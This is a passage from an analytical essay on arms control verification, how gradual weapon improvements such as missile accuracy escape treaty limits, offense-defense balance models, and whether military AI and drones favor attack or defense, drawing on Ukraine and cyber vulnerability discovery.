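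Space technology, by contrast, became harder to limit. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections, because American officials were confident that their own intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from a bomb. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union developed spacecraft that could maneuver close to other satellites and dock with them, whether to repair them or to wreck them. Armies and businesses also came to rely on satellites for navigation, surveillance and communications.

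Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems, and the Americans couldn't find a way to prove that it wasn't a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a full ban was impossible to verify, and that the inspections needed to improve verification could reveal too much about American satellites.

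The talks on anti-satellite weapons were stuck in June 1979, when the two superpowers signed the SALT II agreement on missiles, and again in 1987, when they signed the ban on intermediate-range missiles. A breakdown in relations therefore doesn't easily explain the deadlock. Comparing these negotiations provides the best evidence for the theory because it holds the two countries and the state of their relations roughly constant, but it doesn't control for how much each wanted the weapon. In 1984 the United States was developing both an anti-satellite missile and defenses against Soviet missiles, and a government that wants to keep building has a strong reason to say that a ban can't be verified.

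### Why can inspectors check reactors but not laboratories?

Nuclear technology and biotechnology both make it hard to tell a weapons program from a peaceful one. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and the work looks much the same until a country starts to build the weapon. By the mid-1950s, American officials had concluded that only inspectors with full access could check what a plant was doing.

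States accepted nuclear inspections under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because, Vaynman and Volpe argue, inspectors learned little about anything besides nuclear activities. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use the inspections to steal industrial secrets, but they were concerned only about nuclear ones. They also saw an advantage in letting the Soviets confirm that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb, since this gave the Soviets less reason to attack.

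Even for nuclear technology, the right amount of inspection depends on what a treaty bans. Plants that produce bomb material are large, few and slow. Turning the material into a bomb is quicker, and a state can hide this work at an ordinary military base and pass it off as testing of conventional explosives. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran therefore provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of military bases. Coe and Vaynman consider this a sensible compromise. Inspectors at the bases could have identified targets for a future air campaign.

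Limits on biological weapons are much harder to verify. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, points out that a few kilograms of agent could sicken or kill many thousands of people. The equipment to make that much might fit in one room, and almost all of it has legitimate uses. A state doesn't need a stockpile, because it can keep starter cultures, take over a drug plant when it wants a weapon, and have results in days.

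The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no system for verifying compliance. According to the appendix to Vaynman and Volpe's article, the drafters left one out because the Soviet Union would not have accepted inspections. The Soviet Union then ran a huge secret weapons program despite the treaty. When anthrax broke out near one of its facilities in Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that weapons work had gone on there.

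From 1995 to 2001 the member states of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add a protocol with declarations and visits. They instructed their negotiators to find measures that were "reliable" and also "as non-intrusive as possible" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025), two requirements that were hard to reconcile.

The United States rejected the draft Biological Weapons Protocol on 25 July 2001. In the speech announcing the decision, published as USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Ambassador Donald Mahley said that the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, and possibly tens of thousands. Inspectors could visit only a few, and their visits would put trade secrets and biodefense research at risk. He contrasted this with the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so companies make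 them in a limited number of recognizable plants, which inspectors can list and visit.

Mahley also said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible "would still not provide useful, accurate, or complete information". If so, biological weapons are harder to control than Coe and Vaynman's model allows. They assume that enough access can always guarantee that cheating is detected, and that the danger lies in what else the access reveals. When a state can make a weapon in one room within days, even unlimited access may not guarantee detection.

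Many other governments thought the same draft was flawed but struck a reasonable balance between inspection and secrecy, according to NTI, an American organization that works on nuclear and biological threats. They may have judged the evidence differently, but they also had less to lose from inspections than the United States, which had the largest declared biodefense program of any country in the talks and one of the largest biotechnology industries. Vaynman and Volpe give each technology one score for the whole world, but how much an inspector would see depends on the country.

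Politics was probably enough to stop the protocol anyway. The talks required consensus, and Ward describes several groups with incompatible aims:

- Russia wanted precise definitions and permitted quantities of germs. Ward suspects that it meant to give a continuing weapons program legal cover.
- Many developing countries wanted money and technical help, and proposed cutting back the random visits if there were too many requests for assistance.
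- Iran, India, Pakistan and China wanted to end the export controls that kept sensitive equipment from countries under suspicion.
- The European Union wanted something close to the chemical treaty, while American agencies disagreed among themselves about whether that could work.

Ward was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, so he has an interest in spreading the blame. But the demands are in the negotiating record, and a group including China, Iran and Pakistan had already refused in May 2001 to treat the chairman's compromise as the basis for a final deal. The United States still made the outcome worse than it had to be. The chairman decided not to continue without American participation, and the Arms Control Association reported that, at the end of that year, the United States was the only country that wanted to abolish the negotiating group.

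### How much does technology explain?

The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in the data that states reached in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe count it as moderate support because it has no means of verification and the Soviet Union violated it. They argue that the agreement was possible because the United States saw little military use for biological weapons. It had renounced them on its own in 1969 and wrongly assumed that the Soviet Union had little reason to cheat. In the earlier example, this is like A believing that B gains almost nothing by cheating, so A hardly needs to look. A state may sign an unverified ban on a weapon it doesn't want, but the ban won't restrain a rival that wants the weapon.

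The same treaty exposes a weakness in the coding. Chemical technology and biotechnology since 1953 have identical scores, with low distinguishability, few military uses and many civilian ones. Yet Vaynman and Volpe group chemicals with nuclear technology but place biology in the dead zone. They justify this by pointing to the debates at the time. The chemical industry was already heavily regulated, had few secrets left and gave way to governments, while biotechnology companies fought inspections to protect valuable research. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the scores, and someone who knew only the scores could not have predicted which of the two treaties would have inspectors.

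Aircraft raise a similar doubt. Coe and Vaynman quote British and American officials in the 1920s and 1930s who thought limits on air forces were hopeless because factories could switch quickly from airliners to bombers. Yet Vaynman and Volpe rate military aircraft as easy to distinguish from civilian aircraft for the whole period from 1903 to 2020. Moving interwar aircraft to the dead zone would help the theory, since the great powers never agreed to limit them. But the example shows how much the theory's fit depends on how researchers classify technologies, and Vaynman and Volpe classified them knowing which talks had failed. They also set a low standard for success, counting machine guns as a technology with agreements even though the guns are still common.

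The case comparisons also give no estimate of how much of the pattern comes from technology and how much from politics or a weapon's military value. They assume that other things are equal, which was plainly untrue in several cases. No state tried hard to limit early firearms, and the lack of an agreement on hypersonic vehicles may have little to do with inspection.

Political explanations mostly concern whether governments want a treaty. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. That fits the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let them keep nuclear weapons while most other countries agreed not to acquire them. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) adds that governments have sought treaties for military advantage as well as for disarmament and stability. A government that wants an advantage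 may refuse a treaty even if inspectors could easily verify compliance.

The political and technological explanations are compatible. Politics and military value determine how much a government would give up for a treaty, and technology determines how much secrecy it would lose and how much risk it would take on. The evidence suggests that once governments want to limit a technology, they can do so much more easily if its military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart, and that they are unlikely to reach a verifiable treaty on a technology in the dead zone.

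For such technologies, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do instead of what they own. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, for example, banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but left governments free to make them, so nobody had to inspect laboratories. The drawback is that a state learns of a violation only after the attack. It may be able to accept that risk if it could still retaliate, but not if the weapon's first use could decide the war.

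## Why are gradual improvements hard to limit?

Most arms treaties limit things that outsiders can count, such as ships, silos and missile launchers. Inspectors may count every copy of a weapon and still miss an improvement that makes each one more dangerous. For example, an air force can load new software into missiles without removing them from their silos. Many small changes of this kind can add up to a large shift in military power, even though none of them looks like a new weapon.

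### More weapons or better ones

In *Arms Races*, Huntington (1958) distinguished two ways to build up military strength. A state can add more of the weapons it already has (a quantitative increase) or replace them with new, more effective kinds (a qualitative increase). The dreadnought race was qualitative at first and then quantitative.

Huntington thought quantitative races were more dangerous than qualitative ones. They take a growing share of money and people from civilian life, and governments stir up hostility toward the rival to justify the sacrifice. In a qualitative race, a government mainly has to decide how soon to replace its old weapons, and the race can cost less. British naval spending fell from about £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867, while ironclads were replacing wooden battleships. Each new weapon also lets both sides start again almost equal, because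 rival laboratories tend to make the same discoveries at about the same time. The Soviet Union tested a hydrogen weapon only ten months after the United States.

He therefore favored treaties that limit numbers and leave states free to compete in quality. Governments can control how many ships they build much more easily than scientific progress. He warned that a ban on testing intercontinental missiles might be disastrous if both sides responded by building more aircraft and bases.

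This argument assumes that equal forces are safe, which isn't true when each side could gain a lot by striking first. Huntington's categories also fit poorly when a weapon keeps its name and shape but gets a little better every year. Nuclear missiles improved this way, and the two sides ended up with equal forces but feared a first strike.

### How accuracy made the same missiles more threatening

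An underground missile silo can survive a nuclear explosion unless the warhead lands close to it. The lethal radius (LR) is the greatest distance at which the explosion still destroys the silo. The circular error probable (CEP) measures the typical miss: half of the warheads land within this distance of the target, and half land farther away. If the warheads scatter evenly around the target, the chance that one of them destroys it is

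1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

When the two distances are equal, the exponent is 1 and the chance is one half, as the definition of CEP requires. The table uses a lethal radius of 200 meters.

| Typical miss (CEP) | Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Silos left out of 1,000 after one warhead is fired at each | Silos destroyed by a missile with three warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 16% | About 840 | 0.5 |
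| 200 m | 50% | 500 | 1.5 |
| 100 m | 94% | About 60 | 2.8 |

A missile that typically misses by 400 meters can destroy a city in retaliation, but it is a poor weapon against silos. If the typical miss shrinks to 100 meters, a force of these missiles can threaten most of the rival's silos in a first strike. If each side still has 1,000 missiles, a treaty inspector who counts them will find no change.

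Multiple warheads make improvements in missile accuracy more dangerous. At an accuracy of 400 meters, an attacker needs about two three-warhead missiles for each silo it destroys. At 100 meters, an attacker with 1,000 such missiles could fire 334 at 1,000 silos, destroy all but about 60 and keep 666 missiles in reserve.

Greater accuracy is also worth much more than a bigger bomb. Close to a nuclear explosion, the blast pressure is roughly proportional to the yield divided by the cube of the distance, as Hafemeister (1983), in *Science and society test VIII*, shows. Doubling the lethal radius therefore takes eight times the yield. Halving the typical miss has the same effect on the formula, so it does as much as replacing a 170-kiloton warhead with one of about 1.4 megatons. (By Hafemeister's figures, a lethal radius of about 200 meters is realistic for a 170-kiloton warhead against the hardened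 American silos of the time.)

Building stronger silos doesn't help much. Hafemeister calculates that a 750-kiloton warhead can destroy a silo from 335 meters away if the silo is built to withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch. If engineers strengthen the silo to withstand 5,000, the warhead has to land within 245 meters, but the attacker can offset that by reducing its typical miss distance by about a quarter.

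American missiles improved far more than that. Hafemeister puts their typical miss at about five miles in 1954 and a quarter of a mile in 1970, a twentyfold gain in accuracy. In principle, the United States could have cut the yield of its warheads by a factor of 8,000 and kept the same chance of destroying a given target. It cut yields by a factor of about 100, and the rest of the gain helped its missiles destroy stronger silos more reliably. Smaller warheads also made it possible to put several on one missile.

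During this period, the explosive power of a typical American warhead fell sharply while the danger to Soviet silos grew. Wohlstetter (1974) complained in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* that people used "arms" without saying whether they meant budgets, launchers, warheads, total explosive energy or performance. These measures can move in opposite directions, so a treaty that reduces one may leave a state no safer.

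The formula leaves out much of what could go wrong in a real attack. If a fifth of the missiles fail, the 94 percent chance falls to 75 percent. An error in the guidance system can shift all the impacts away from the target, and one warhead's explosion can destroy the next warhead to arrive. No country can rehearse an attack on a thousand silos. The country under attack might also launch its missiles before the warheads arrive, and its submarines could still strike back. Even so, the formula shows why military planners cared so much about improving accuracy by a few hundred meters.

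### Technology creep

In 1978 the journalist Deborah Shapley wrote three articles in *Science* about what she called "technology creep", in which small gains in several fields build up until a weapon can do something that experts had considered impossible. In *The motivations and unintended consequences of the US pursuit of missile defense*, Sankaran (2025) adds that political leaders typically don't examine beforehand how the improved weapon will affect the risk of war.

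Much of the improvement in American missile accuracy came from Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Draper spent decades improving inertial navigation, in which instruments calculate a vehicle's position from its own movements. He and his colleagues would have been just as happy to improve navigation for airliners, but it was the US Air Force that was willing to pay for very high accuracy. The Air Force wanted to be able to hit Soviet missiles, and its supporters argued that the Soviets would develop accurate missiles whatever the United States did. Senior officials made no concerted effort to determine how the technology would affect the nuclear balance.

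A treaty usually needs a definite event to prohibit, such as building a new ship or deploying a new missile. Technology creep may not involve one. An article in The New York Review of Books estimated that the Minuteman III, an American missile, typically missed by 600 to 800 feet, and reported that the Air Force was improving its guidance software. Satellites could not have photographed that change. The uncertainty in the estimate also matters, because with the 200-meter lethal radius used above, a typical miss of 800 feet gives a 37 percent chance of destroying a silo, while a typical miss of 600 feet gives 56 percent.

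Planners who can't see a rival's improvements tend to assume the worst. In the 1960s the Pentagon prepared for a Soviet missile defense that was more capable than even the high-end intelligence estimates predicted. In 1968 its director of research, John Foster, testified that the United States had acquired missiles with multiple warheads to stay ahead of anything it could imagine the Soviets doing. Sankaran reports that by the late 1960s the United States could kill half the Soviet population and destroy 80 percent of Soviet industry, although the Pentagon had decided that killing 20 percent of the population and destroying half the industry would be enough to deter an attack.

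Later, American officials feared that their own silos had become vulnerable. The New York Review of Books reported on an August 1980 speech by Defense Secretary Harold Brown about planning for this danger. The proposed American solution was the MX, a missile that could move between shelters. But the MX would also carry up to ten warheads and be more accurate than the Minuteman, so it would put more Soviet silos at risk.

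The alarm over the Soviet buildup of the 1970s was exaggerated. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) finds that American analysts overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and that it was 1988 before the Soviet Union deployed missiles that typically missed by only about 220 meters. When outsiders can't measure an improvement, fear of it can therefore cause an arms race years before it exists.

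Technology creep depends on deliberate support, however. Draper's laboratory needed money for decades, and the Air Force supplied it for a clear military purpose. A government that wanted to stop the improvements could have cut the funding. But it would have had no good way to show its rival that it had done so, or to learn whether its rival had done the same.

### When limits push competition elsewhere

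If a treaty limits only part of a military force, governments can spend the money they save on the rest. Huntington argued that most successful arms agreements shift competition from one area to others and rarely disarm anyone.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers for Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. It also limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but not how many cruisers each navy could build. The major navies soon began building cruisers at or near those limits, and some quietly exceeded the weight limit. Britain and the United States competed in cruisers until the London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the size of their cruiser fleets.

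The Washington treaty also let the United States and Japan convert some unfinished warships into aircraft carriers. Two of the ships Japan converted, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Huntington thought the treaty succeeded partly because many people, especially in the United States, already believed the battleship was past its peak. Governments may find it easiest to give up a weapon when they expect another to replace it.

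The treaty still stopped an expensive battleship race, and cruisers were cheaper and less threatening than battleships. A limit does more harm when it leaves open a kind of competition that rewards striking first, as happened with nuclear missiles.

According to Hafemeister, President Johnson said in 1967 that the money spent on space had been worth it because satellites showed him how many missiles the enemy had. The 1972 SALT I agreement froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers for five years but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The United States put Minuteman IIIs with three warheads each into 550 silos that had held single-warhead missiles, adding 1,100 warheads without adding a launcher. The Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s with larger missiles, some carrying eight or ten warheads.

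The United States had started to deploy missiles with multiple warheads in 1970, before SALT I, so the treaty did not cause this change. Each government had proposed banning them, but on terms that the other would not accept. The Americans had already tested the technology, so they wanted to stop further tests and asked for on-site inspections. The Soviets had not yet tested it, so they wanted to ban production but allow testing.

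The editors of a 1987 reprint of Huntington's article thought the United States should have followed the British navy's old rule against introducing a weapon that would make its own fleet obsolete. By that rule, the United States would have expected the Soviets to copy its multiple warheads and threaten American silos. But Huntington agreed with the Admiralty that Britain was right to break the rule and build the dreadnought first. The rule works only if rivals also hold back, and a ban on tests might have let each side check that the other was doing so.

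### Limits on quality that states can check

A treaty can limit some improvements if a state has to test them in the open. A military is unlikely to depend on a missile it has never tested. An intercontinental missile flies thousands of kilometers during a test, and other states can use radars, ships and satellites to watch it release its warheads.

The SALT II agreement of 1979 relied on each missile type's test record, so nobody had to look inside individual missiles to count their warheads. It treated every missile of a type that had been tested with multiple warheads as if it carried them, and it barred both sides from testing existing types with more warheads than before. It also prohibited encrypting test signals if that would prevent the other side from checking compliance.

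SALT II also included a rule meant to limit gradual improvements directly. Each side could introduce only one new type of light intercontinental missile. To stop governments from passing off a new missile as an old one, the agreement defined a new type partly as one that differed from its predecessor by more than 5 percent in length, diameter, launch weight or the weight it could deliver. The Reagan administration later accused the Soviet Union of breaking this rule with a missile that the Soviets had presented as an updated version of an older one. The two sides could measure a missile's size fairly well, but they could still argue about whether a series of changes had produced a new weapon.

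Accuracy was harder to limit because an outsider can see where a test warhead lands but may not know exactly where the crew was aiming. In 1977 the Carter administration proposed limiting flight tests of intercontinental missiles to six a year. This would have made accuracy harder to improve and left each side less confident in a first strike. The Soviet Union rejected the package of proposals that included this limit. SALT II limited the number of warheads but not their accuracy.

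Limits on tests can also fail after governments agree on them. In the mid-1990s, American and Russian negotiators tried to separate defenses against shorter-range missiles from defenses against intercontinental ones. They used an interceptor speed of 3 kilometers per second as one dividing line. They also agreed that neither side would test these interceptors against targets that traveled faster than 5 kilometers per second or had a range of more than 3,500 kilometers. Radar can measure these speeds and ranges during a test.

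The United States left the treaty limiting missile defenses in 2002. Sankaran recounts that American officials ridiculed Russian fears that SM-3 interceptors, designed for regional defense, might one day hit intercontinental missiles. Congress later ordered a test of a new version against that kind of target, and the test succeeded in 2020. The newest radar for the ships that carry these interceptors is almost 100 times as sensitive as the one it replaces. The United States still says its defenses are not meant to stop a Russian or Chinese attack, but Russian and Chinese planners have to consider what a few more improvements could make possible.

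### When more of the same weapon changes the balance

Two states can also shift the offense-defense balance by adding equal numbers of the same weapons. Fortifying an entire border is worth far more than twice as much as fortifying half of it, because an attacker can go around the shorter line. The cost of attacking relative to defending can therefore change as both sides spend more, even if technology stays the same.

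*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies this effect with two simple models. In both, growth on each side first helps the attacker and later the defender.

Their invasion model divides a border into points where an attacker might try to break through. Suppose there are 10 points, and each side can use at most 10,000 troops at any one of them before they get in each other's way. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker fills as many points as it can to the 10,000-troop limit, and loses two soldiers for every defender at those points.

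| Troops on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 8,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 12,000 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 12,000 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 8,000 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 0 |

As both armies grow, the attacker can at first send more troops through weak points. Eventually the defender has enough troops everywhere to keep the attacker from overwhelming any one point. In this example, a treaty that cut both armies from 50,000 to 25,000 would make an invasion easier, since 10,000 attackers could break through instead of none.

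The model assumes that the defender fights at the border, that every point is equally easy to defend, and that no reinforcements arrive during the battle. It also assumes that each side's losses rise in proportion to the size of the opposing force. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that reasonable changes to these assumptions, including adding reinforcements, do not change the basic pattern. A much more detailed model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen variables, produces the same pattern.

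The Normandy landings of 1944 show both sides of the effect. Allied deception forced Germany to spread its troops among several plausible landing sites, and the Allies were already suffering from congestion on one of their five beaches. If the armies on both sides had been much larger, Germany might have been able to defend every site well, but if they had been much smaller, the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve their aims.

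The second model concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers can exploit because the developers don't yet know about them. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds and fixes D. If each side's discoveries are independent of the other's, the attacker can expect to have

A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. In a program with 100 flaws, if each side finds 10, the defender will on average have fixed one of the attacker's 10, which leaves nine. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25. At 90 each, the number falls back to nine, and at 100 each it falls to zero.

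This helps settle an older argument about whether defenders gain much by looking for flaws. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that they gain little, because attackers are unlikely to find the same ones. In the model, he is nearly right when defenders find a few flaws, since fixing 10 out of 100 removes only a tenth of what an attacker could use, but he is wrong when defenders find most of them.

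The software model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that each flaw, down to the last, takes the same effort to find. If both sides use similar tools and tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better than the formula predicts. But real programs change constantly, and a defender that fixes old flaws more slowly than its programmers add new ones will never reach the safe end of the curve. Even after a developer fixes a flaw, attackers can keep using it against anyone who hasn't installed the update.

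The pattern holds only if the defender can cover every weak point and full coverage of a point is enough to stop an attack there. Missile defense probably doesn't meet the first condition. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of hitting. On average, four percent of the missiles will get through. The ship can expect 0.4 missiles to get through if 10 attack, and four if 100 attack, even if it fires 200 interceptors at the 100. A solid wall of interceptors might stop them all, but the interceptors would get in each other's way.

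*Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that growth in numbers has more predictable effects than a new kind of weapon, because armies have to learn by trial and error how to use a new weapon. That is plausible, but to predict the effects of growth, a forecaster still has to know how close the defender is to covering every weak point. This is harder to judge for a large program, where nobody knows how many flaws remain, than for a border, where a general can count the crossing points.

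## Does military AI favor attack or defense?

Military AI both increases the number of weapons an army can use and introduces new kinds. Software that can fly a drone lets an army use far more drones than it has pilots, but commanders still have to learn by trial and error what such a force can do. The effect on the offense-defense balance may also differ between land warfare and cyberattacks. On land, an attacker has to move soldiers across ground that the defender is watching, while a cyberattacker has no ground to cross and can try the same weakness on a thousand targets in an afternoon.

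### What AI changes on the battlefield

Armies collect more satellite pictures, drone video and intercepted radio traffic than their analysts can study. AI can sort this material in minutes and pick out what looks like a tank under a net. It can help with targeting by suggesting which gun should fire or steering a drone through the last stretch of its flight. It makes large numbers of aircraft easier to use, because a force no longer needs a trained person for each one. It also helps deceive an enemy by coordinating hundreds of decoys and false radio signals to look like a real brigade.

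Attackers and defenders can both use all of this. An army that finds enemy tanks more easily can use the knowledge to stop an invasion or to clear the way for its own.

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND Corporation study, splits warfare into four contests instead of predicting the course of a whole war. The contests are quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense. According to ScienceBlog's account of the study, *The Next War Will Be Won*, the RAND team asked how each contest would change if human brainpower were no longer a limit.

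For quantity against quality, the team used Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the time of the First World War. If every aircraft can fire at any enemy aircraft, then

fighting strength = quality × number²

A force's strength grows with the square of its numbers because a larger force has more aircraft shooting and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. If 300 jets, each nine times as effective as a cheap drone, fight 950 drones, the jets' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500. The drones win, with about 300 left.

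Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly a nine-to-one advantage over the American P-51 in 1945, and the RAND team doubts that any side could do much better against a capable rival. Three times as many aircraft are enough to cancel that advantage. Buying that many used to cost more than was saved by choosing a less capable aircraft, but China's crewed J-20 costs an estimated 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58. At those prices, three robotic fighters cost about 64 percent as much as one J-20. The team therefore expects AI to favor quantity.

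This result depends heavily on the squared term. If short range or crowded airspace lets only a few drones reach the jets at a time, strength grows in proportion to numbers rather than to their square. Matching 300 jets then takes 2,700 drones, which would cost nearly twice as much as the jets. The square law fits a melee over open water better than a column of drones flying down a valley toward a battery of guns.

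Large numbers of cheap weapons are most dangerous to a military that relies on a few expensive platforms. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that the United States is especially exposed because so much of its strength is in aircraft carriers, advanced fighters and missile defenses, which weapons costing thousands of dollars may be able to destroy. Whether this helps attack or defense depends on which side needs the expensive platforms. In a war over Taiwan, China would have to move an invasion fleet across about 100 miles of water, but American ships coming to defend Taiwan would have to cross an ocean.

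The team expects hiders to keep up with finders. They imagine "fog of war machines", software that continuously plans deception, such as moving decoys, faking radio traffic and timing troop movements for when no satellite is overhead. Combining reports from many sensors into one picture is an NP-hard problem, meaning no known method is sure to solve large cases quickly. But a finder doesn't always need a perfect picture, because an army with thousands of cheap drones can waste some of them attacking decoys.

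The study team expects less change in command. Officers at headquarters and in the field each know things the others don't, and giving either group a smarter computer doesn't remove that gap. The team therefore thinks mission command, in which senior officers set the goal and local units decide how to reach it, will survive. Overall, it advises the American military to look for ways to use "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience".

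### Why the defender should gain on land

Fearon asks whether conquest gets easier, a question these verdicts don't directly answer, in an essay for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He uses "AGI" broadly, to cover any present or future computing that does what until recently only people could do, or what people can't do at all.

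Fearon guesses that defense will gain once more than one state has military AI. AI increases firepower and improves targeting, which should favor defenders because attackers have to leave cover and cross ground to take territory. Attackers can use the same improved fire to suppress defenders during the advance, but Fearon sees no reason why better sensors should help that fire more than they help defenders hit troops in the open. He adds that defenders may get much more sophisticated mines, which they can control.

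The effect on the cost ratio can be large. Suppose an attacker must get 100 vehicles across a defended strip. If the defender destroys half of them, the attacker has to send 200. If AI raises the share destroyed to 80 percent, the attacker has to send 500, or 2.5 times as many. Even if the attacker's own AI means the defender needs twice the forces to keep destroying 80 percent, the offense-defense balance, Y/X, still rises by a quarter. For AI to favor the attacker, better fire would have to hurt dug-in defenders more than it hurts moving vehicles.

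Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion from the way modern armies already fight. When firepower is overwhelming, an army that concentrates its forces risks having them destroyed. Defenders spread out, hide, and give up ground slowly while they bring in reserves. A very capable AI might find the route through such a defense with the fewest losses, but Weisiger expects even that route to bring heavy losses. He thinks well-supplied positions defended with advanced AI would be even harder to take.

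But defenders have to move too. Troops in a trench need food, ammunition and replacements, and drones can find supply trucks as easily as they can find an attacker's tanks. An attacker who can watch every road behind the front may be able to starve a position without storming it. This weakens Fearon's argument most where the defender depends on one or two roads, and least where the defender has built up stocks.

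### Surprise, swarms and speed

Fearon makes an exception for surprise. If a state that wanted to seize territory got better targeting first, it could do so before its rivals adapted. His example is a Chinese attempt to disable American forces in the Western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. He thinks the United States and its partners could protect their own missiles by putting them on submarines, bombers and mobile launchers, but this takes time, and a surprise attack could come first.

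In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled small drones deep into Russia and used them to attack bombers at their airfields. The raid gained no territory, but it exploited a first-strike advantage, which Jervis distinguished from the ease of conquest. AI could increase that advantage by making such raids easier to plan and carry out, even while it makes a ground invasion harder.

Swarms are the second part of the case for attack. Weisiger accepts that large groups of drones acting together at superhuman speed could overwhelm local defenses, and that constant surveillance could make the battlefield nearly transparent. These changes might remove what now makes an offensive so difficult. They correspond to the stage in Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model when an attacker can overwhelm a few points because the defender doesn't have enough forces to cover them all. But cheap drones also let the defender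 cover more points, and with enough drones the defender regains the advantage.

The defense analyst Paul Scharre, in *Hyperwar*, raises the possibility that AI will speed up battle until people can't follow it. AI speeds up decisions much more than it speeds up vehicles, which can help the defender even though the attacker chooses when to start. If an attacker needs 48 hours to drive through a gap in the line, and the defender's staff takes 30 hours to understand the attack and issue orders, reserves that need another 24 hours to arrive will be six hours late. If software cuts the staff work to three hours, the reserves arrive after 27 hours, in time to stop the attacker getting through. The attacker gains less from quick staff work because it made its plan before the battle began.

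The same arithmetic favors the attacker if a swarm can break a position in two hours, before any reserve can move. The outcome then depends largely on whether weapons are already in place when the attack begins.

Weisiger and Fearon both expect any such advantage to shrink. Weisiger points out that an effective system becomes the enemy's favorite target, so an army would have to replace it constantly. Fearon thinks the state that benefits most may be the one that uses AI to make its weapons factories far more productive. He also thinks that getting officials, firms and workers to change what they do is a political problem that AI can't solve.

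### What the war in Ukraine can and can't show

Drones now watch most of the front in Ukraine, and neither army can gather many vehicles near it without drawing fire. Russia took roughly 5,000 square kilometers in 2025, a little under 1 percent of the country. British officials estimated Russian casualties that year at about 400,000 killed and wounded, or about 80 per square kilometer gained. One would expect such slow advances and very high casualties from Fearon's argument.

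Drones aren't the only cause. Ukraine's summer 2023 offensive stalled largely in minefields, before small attack drones had become so common. Losses also depend on how an army fights, as Biddle's research on earlier battles would suggest, and Russia has accepted casualties that few other governments would. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, where its opponent was weaker and had little protection against them.

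Surprise attacks could still work, at least for a time. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed a thinly held stretch of the Russian border and took about 1,000 square kilometers of the Kursk region within weeks. Russia had recovered nearly all of it by the following spring, partly by using drones to attack the few roads that supplied the Ukrainians. The episode fits the exception for surprise, and it also shows that drones can help an attacker cut off troops defending captured ground.

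None of this tests autonomous weapons. After visiting Ukraine, Scharre (2024) reported in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that most of the drones there had remote pilots and were useless without a radio link. Both sides therefore jammed the links. They have also hung nets over roads and positions, as Weisiger describes. A drone that can find and strike a target on its own has no link to jam, and an army can launch more of these drones than it has pilots.

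By 2025 both armies in the war were flying many drones on long fiber-optic cables, which jamming can't affect, and the front still moved slowly. So making drones immune to jamming doesn't seem to be enough to restore fast offensives. But each of those drones still needed a pilot, so the war provides little evidence about what happens when ten times as many arrive at once.

The arguments and the evidence from Ukraine lean toward defense in a land war between two armies that have both adopted AI, but toward attack in sudden strikes on ships, aircraft and bases left exposed.

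### One search for two purposes

Attackers and defenders both search software for flaws, whether to exploit them or fix them, so an AI system that is good at this search helps both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare, leaves open which side gains more. Companies have announced AI agents that look for flaws and fix them, and some researchers have suggested using AI to rewrite large bodies of old code to make it more secure.

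Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws leaves out the time it takes to write a patch and get everyone to install it. The table adds this delay, using made-up numbers of days since both sides learned of the flaw.

| | Attacker can use the flaw | Patch is ready | Target has installed it | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Day 30 | Day 20 | Day 80 | 50 |
| AI makes programming ten times as fast for both sides | Day 3 | Day 2 | Day 62 | 59 |
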